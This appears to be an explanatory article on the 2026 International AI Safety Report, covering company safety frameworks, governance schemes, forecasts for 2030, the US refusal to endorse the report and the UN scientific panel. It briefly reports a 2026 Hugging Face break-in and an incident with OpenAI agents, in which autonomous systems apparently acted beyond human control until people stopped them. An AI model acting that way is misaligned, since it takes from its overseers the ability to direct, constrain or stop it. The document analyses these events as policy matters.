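A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a company's published plan for testing and controlling its most capable models. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. A typical framework commits the company to tests designed to reveal everything a model can do. It also sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger protection, such as tighter security around the model's weights, restricted access or a pause in development.

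Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. They relied on a list by METR and included frameworks that companies had "published or announced". Over half dated from 2025. With at least seven new frameworks and at most five older ones, the total had indeed more than doubled. The Australian government's summary mistakenly dates all 12 to 2025.

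No Chinese company is on the list, yet Chinese developers made eight of the ten models the update cites as examples of open-weight progress. The frameworks were therefore missing from a part of the field where other safeguards were also weakest.

The count measures how many companies have written frameworks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it was unknown whether these frameworks reduce harm. Many of the measures are voluntary. One study found that companies kept their earlier promises to the White House unevenly, doing best on marking AI content and worst on securing model weights. Many frameworks don't connect a capability to the harm it might cause, so readers have to guess from how a company reacts what level of risk it accepts.

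Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, a practice borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. But the OECD examined 20 organisations and found that few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked in practice.

A count of frameworks reveals little about what they commit companies to. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, that is, regardless of what its competitors did. A pause is the strongest measure on the update's list, but a tally like METR's would be the same with or without it. In November, critics cited Anthropic's decision in a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). There is a respectable argument for the change, since a company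 that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful rival.

Anthropic has since changed other parts of its framework, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Applying a threshold still requires judgement. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that AI was far from replacing its researchers, partly because internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. METR's later estimate was close to a doubling, though its range was wide.

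Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, therefore disputes Anthropic's decision that its next model had not crossed the research threshold. He accepts its decisions on biological weapons and thinks its process usually gets good results, but he describes that process as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. He has a point about the research threshold, because an estimate whose range spans the threshold cannot settle whether a model has crossed it, and the company making the decision has a product to sell.

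### From voluntary rules to outside auditors

Governments had begun to ask for some of the same things. The update describes the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme run by the G7 and the OECD, along with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. These emphasise transparency, testing and incident reporting. South Korea's Basic Act on AI and a guide from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN also deal with disclosure, the labelling of AI content and evaluation before release.

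These documents vary greatly in legal force, which the update does little to explain. South Korea's Act is a statute. The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. The G7 scheme and the ASEAN guide are entirely voluntary. The note for China's framework leads instead to SB 53, a Californian law on large AI developers that the text never mentions. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether any of the rules would work, since most dated from 2025.

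The Australian summary calls the companies' commitments "difficult to verify externally". In late 2026 the US government took a step towards outside checks. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed an accord with the White House. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

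The OECD found that few companies check whether their written controls work in practice. An auditor could check this, but the companies will hire the auditors, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

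## The final report and its release before the India summit

Bengio and his team published the 2026 Report on 3 February 2026. The two Key Updates had already presented much of its evidence on capabilities and safeguards, but the full report is far longer, at about 220 pages, and covers more risks. It draws on research published before December 2025, about two months before its release. o3 had appeared during a gap of roughly the same length before the first report, a year earlier.

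### A narrower subject

The 2025 Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The new edition dropped all four as subjects and covered only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation.

He gives two reasons. The first is that a rigorous review is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and researchers know least about the frontier. The second is that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025 to study AI more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment proposed a similar division of labour in 2024.

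One objection is that harms people already suffer get less attention than harms that may come later. Seoighe had raised a related concern about human rights in the interim report. Bengio answers that the UN panel would assess those broader effects, but in February 2026 the panel had published nothing, and its first report was five months away.

The new boundary is also less clear than the definition suggests. The 2026 Report has a full section on scams, deepfakes and non-consensual sexual imagery, although many of the tools used for these are cheap and need no technical skill. It is hard to see why a "nudify" app should count as a frontier risk if a biased hiring system does not.

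Parts of the dropped subjects also appeared under other headings. In the chapter on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. They treat this as a limitation of the technology rather than as bias. They discuss AI's electricity use mainly as something that might slow its progress, not as an environmental problem.

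### Four scenarios for 2030

The most useful new material is about the future. Bengio's team worked with the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, on four scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could come about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need detailed instructions and checking | Larger models and more reasoning stop paying off, or investment drops | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
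| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some mistakes, but are poor at learning new skills | Current methods still bring gains, but smaller ones, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks with only high-level direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers find ways for AI to learn on the job | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
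| Progress accelerates | Human-level remote workers that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though usually not at physical ones | Algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the work of developing AI | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and don't assign them probabilities. The range runs from stagnation to human-level AI, so it can hardly turn out to be wrong, and nobody will learn much by checking it in 2030. It is still helpful to a ministry that has planned for only one of these scenarios.

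By late 2026 the low end of the range already looked too low, at least for the length of tasks AI systems can do. In the stalled scenario, they do tasks that take people hours, but METR estimated in November that leading models could do tasks that take about a working week. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027, well before it does in the scenario where progress continues. But METR tests mostly software tasks, and the AI systems the OECD describes as expert collaborators would also have to deal with other people and learn from experience.

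### Forecasts with numbers

The forecasts are easier to check. Many come from a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in the maths test FrontierMath. Their median forecast was that training and running AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also expected driverless vehicles to remain in limited use in 2030 because of regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance.

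In a pilot study, experts on AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. The estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

Six years of progress in two would be three times the earlier pace. METR estimated in October 2026 that recent progress was about twice as fast as in its baseline period, with a range that extends to three times. That baseline is later and probably faster, so six years of progress in two now seems less remote than the superforecasters thought.

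The forecast that AI will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, at 80% success, is cautious even on the writers' own figures, which are a length of 25 minutes, for a model released in August 2025, and a doubling time of seven months. By January 2030, 53 months later, the length would be:

25 minutes × 2^(53/7) ≈ 79 hours

That is about two working weeks. Bengio and colleagues warn that the test tasks are tidier than real work and that an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses.

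The report's figures for computing power are harder to reconcile. The summary of the chapter on future capabilities says that the largest training runs could use 125 times as much computing power by 2030 without hitting hard limits. The main text gives a figure of about 3,000 times if growth continues at its recent rate of five times a year. Policymakers who read only the summary therefore see a figure about one twenty-fifth as large. At the recent rate, three years of growth gives 125 (5³) and five years gives 3,125 (5⁵). The smaller number might be a deliberately cautious estimate of what is feasible, but the main text also describes growth at current rates as feasible until around 2030.

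### What the writers concluded

Bengio and colleagues report that the contributors largely agree on three core findings: general-purpose AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and risk management is improving but insufficient. The contributors still disagree about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate. For most policy decisions, these disagreements matter more than the agreement about the direction of change.

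The second International AI Safety Report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Some, such as fraud and cyberattacks, have documented cases, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. For others, the evidence is early. For example, AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people.

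The 2026 Report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in that summer tested this conclusion more severely than any other. In its press release on the case, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The 2026 Report had defined the term more narrowly, as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

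The incident did not meet the stricter standard, because people stopped it. It came much closer to meeting the UN panel's definition, and the panel warned that stopping it was no guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today. The February judgement is therefore still correct as worded, but the incident soon showed that the danger was not just theoretical.

Every section of the 2026 Report also lists gaps in the evidence, which is useful to anyone who funds research. In its section on future capabilities, the Report notes that there is almost no empirical work on what happens when AI automates its own development, and that it is unclear how much human oversight this would need or whether slow, large experiments would limit the speed-up.

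### Preparing for safeguards to fail

The final report's main addition to the Key Updates is a section on societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues expect some incidents to happen despite developers' safeguards, so they ask what helps a society resist a shock, keep working through it, recover and adapt. For example, companies that make DNA to order can help prevent a biological attack by screening requests for dangerous sequences. If an attack happens anyway, early detection and contact tracing limit the spread of disease, and stockpiled vaccines and medicines speed up recovery. Governments can then strengthen international biosecurity rules.

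Most of these measures are familiar from other disasters, but there is little evidence on how well they would work against harms from AI. A weakness in one system can also undo preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

AI can also help defenders. In 2025 Google reported that its Big Sleep agent, which searches for unknown software flaws, had helped foil an attempt to exploit one. But attackers can use similar tools, and one study found that they already have the advantage in biosecurity.

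Funding for resilience is modest. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million, and Anthropic announced $10 million for research on AI's economic impact. Bengio and colleagues put industry-linked commitments in the tens of millions of dollars, but also cite a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation. That pledge covers other causes as well, and they don't say how much is for resilience.

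### From publication to Delhi

Two ministers wrote forewords with different emphases. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption and growth, and said the Report would be showcased at the India AI Impact Summit later that month. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote that for India and the Global South safety was closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for fair access to computing power and data. He also listed concentration of power among the Report's subjects, although no section is devoted to it.

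In a launch-day interview with *Transformer*, Yoshua Bengio said that people pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. He also said that some worries had been "only theoretical until this year", and that methods for managing the risks were improving more slowly than AI itself. He did not expect treaties from the Delhi summit, but thought that such meetings help countries coordinate informally.

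The project issued its press release on 3 February and a corrected version two days later. According to the note at the end of the corrected PR Newswire text, the new version added a link to the Report and a quotation from Vaishnaw. The quotation came almost word for word from his foreword. These additions fixed an omission that mattered to the summit's hosts, but the project didn't change the substance of the release, including the misleading claim about software tasks of "multiple hours".

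The summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February. Clare spoke on a panel about trust in AI governance on 20 February, the last scheduled day. The organisers' main product was the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) explains that it was due on the Friday but came out late on Saturday, 21 February. This delay may be why some accounts have the summit ending a day later than others.

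The Declaration is nonbinding and mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists "secure and trusted systems" as one of its seven themes, alongside others that include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. The first reports counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Both the United States and China endorsed it, although the United States had declined to back the Report less than three weeks earlier.

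### The American refusal

In July 2025 the UK government's list of Panel members included Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Commerce Department. The November Key Update lists Panel members among its authors, but she is not there. Either the Americans had begun to withdraw by then or the department had moved her to other work.

On the day of publication, Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, and the US government does not seem to have publicly explained its decision.

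The final Panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. In its publicity, the project describes this as "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That is true with or without the United States, so a casual reader would not notice that the United States had left.

The United States declined to back the Report. Backing it commits a government to no policy, and the Report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. In practice, a government that backs the Report nominates someone to comment on drafts and lets the project list the government's name. The UK government also expects Panel members to promote the findings in their own countries, and after the US refusal there was no American nominee to do this.

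The report lost little scientifically, since American universities employ many of its writers and several leading American developers still reviewed the draft. It lost more politically, because most of the leading developers are American and the US government was best placed to act on the findings.

One possible explanation is that the Trump administration was leaving international bodies in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, but it was still willing to sign international texts on AI. It later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and in June it signed a statement with 34 other countries on a pro-growth approach to AI. It also took some of the risks seriously at home. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June executive order under which developers can voluntarily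 give the government early access to new models.

Its objection may have been to shared international work on AI safety. *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. Around the same time, however, the United States opened talks on AI safety with China, so it did not object to discussing the subject with another government. Although the Report contains no rules, officials who dislike global governance may well see a joint assessment of risks as a first step towards it. This explanation fits the later events best, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

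The mood also changed outside the United States. According to an essay in Lawfare, the G7, a group of large advanced economies, scaled back its earlier concern about AI safety in favour of messages about prosperity.

### The UN panel and the next edition

Bengio soon had a second review to work on, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has 40 members from all regions and a three-year mandate. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

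Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas that the panel covered, including several that the 2026 Report leaves out or covers only briefly, such as the environment, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. The list does not mention copyright. The panel also measured how concentrated AI development is, finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

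The UN panel took on much of the broader work, as Bengio had said it would, but the two reports overlapped a good deal. Both cover jobs, biosecurity, cyberattacks, deepfakes and human autonomy. Both explain that decisive evidence may arrive too late to act on, and neither recommends policies. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel planned shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. The first brief it published, in September, was about the OpenAI agents, a subject well within the Report's narrower scope. This was a sensible choice given the seriousness of the incident, but it weakened the division of labour that had justified the narrowing.

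The overlap may have had some benefit. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in July at which participants thought governments' views of AI risks were converging, partly because of the two reports. However, the UN panel's standing is disputed. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's preliminary report did not establish that the panel was independent.

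The future of the original project is less clear. The UK government has moved the 2025 Report to the project's own website and says that future reports will appear there. No third edition or further Key Update seems to have come out by early December 2026, though both earlier updates were out by that point in 2025. The interim report and both full editions came out shortly before a summit, so the next summit, which Switzerland is due to host in Geneva, would be the natural occasion for a third edition.
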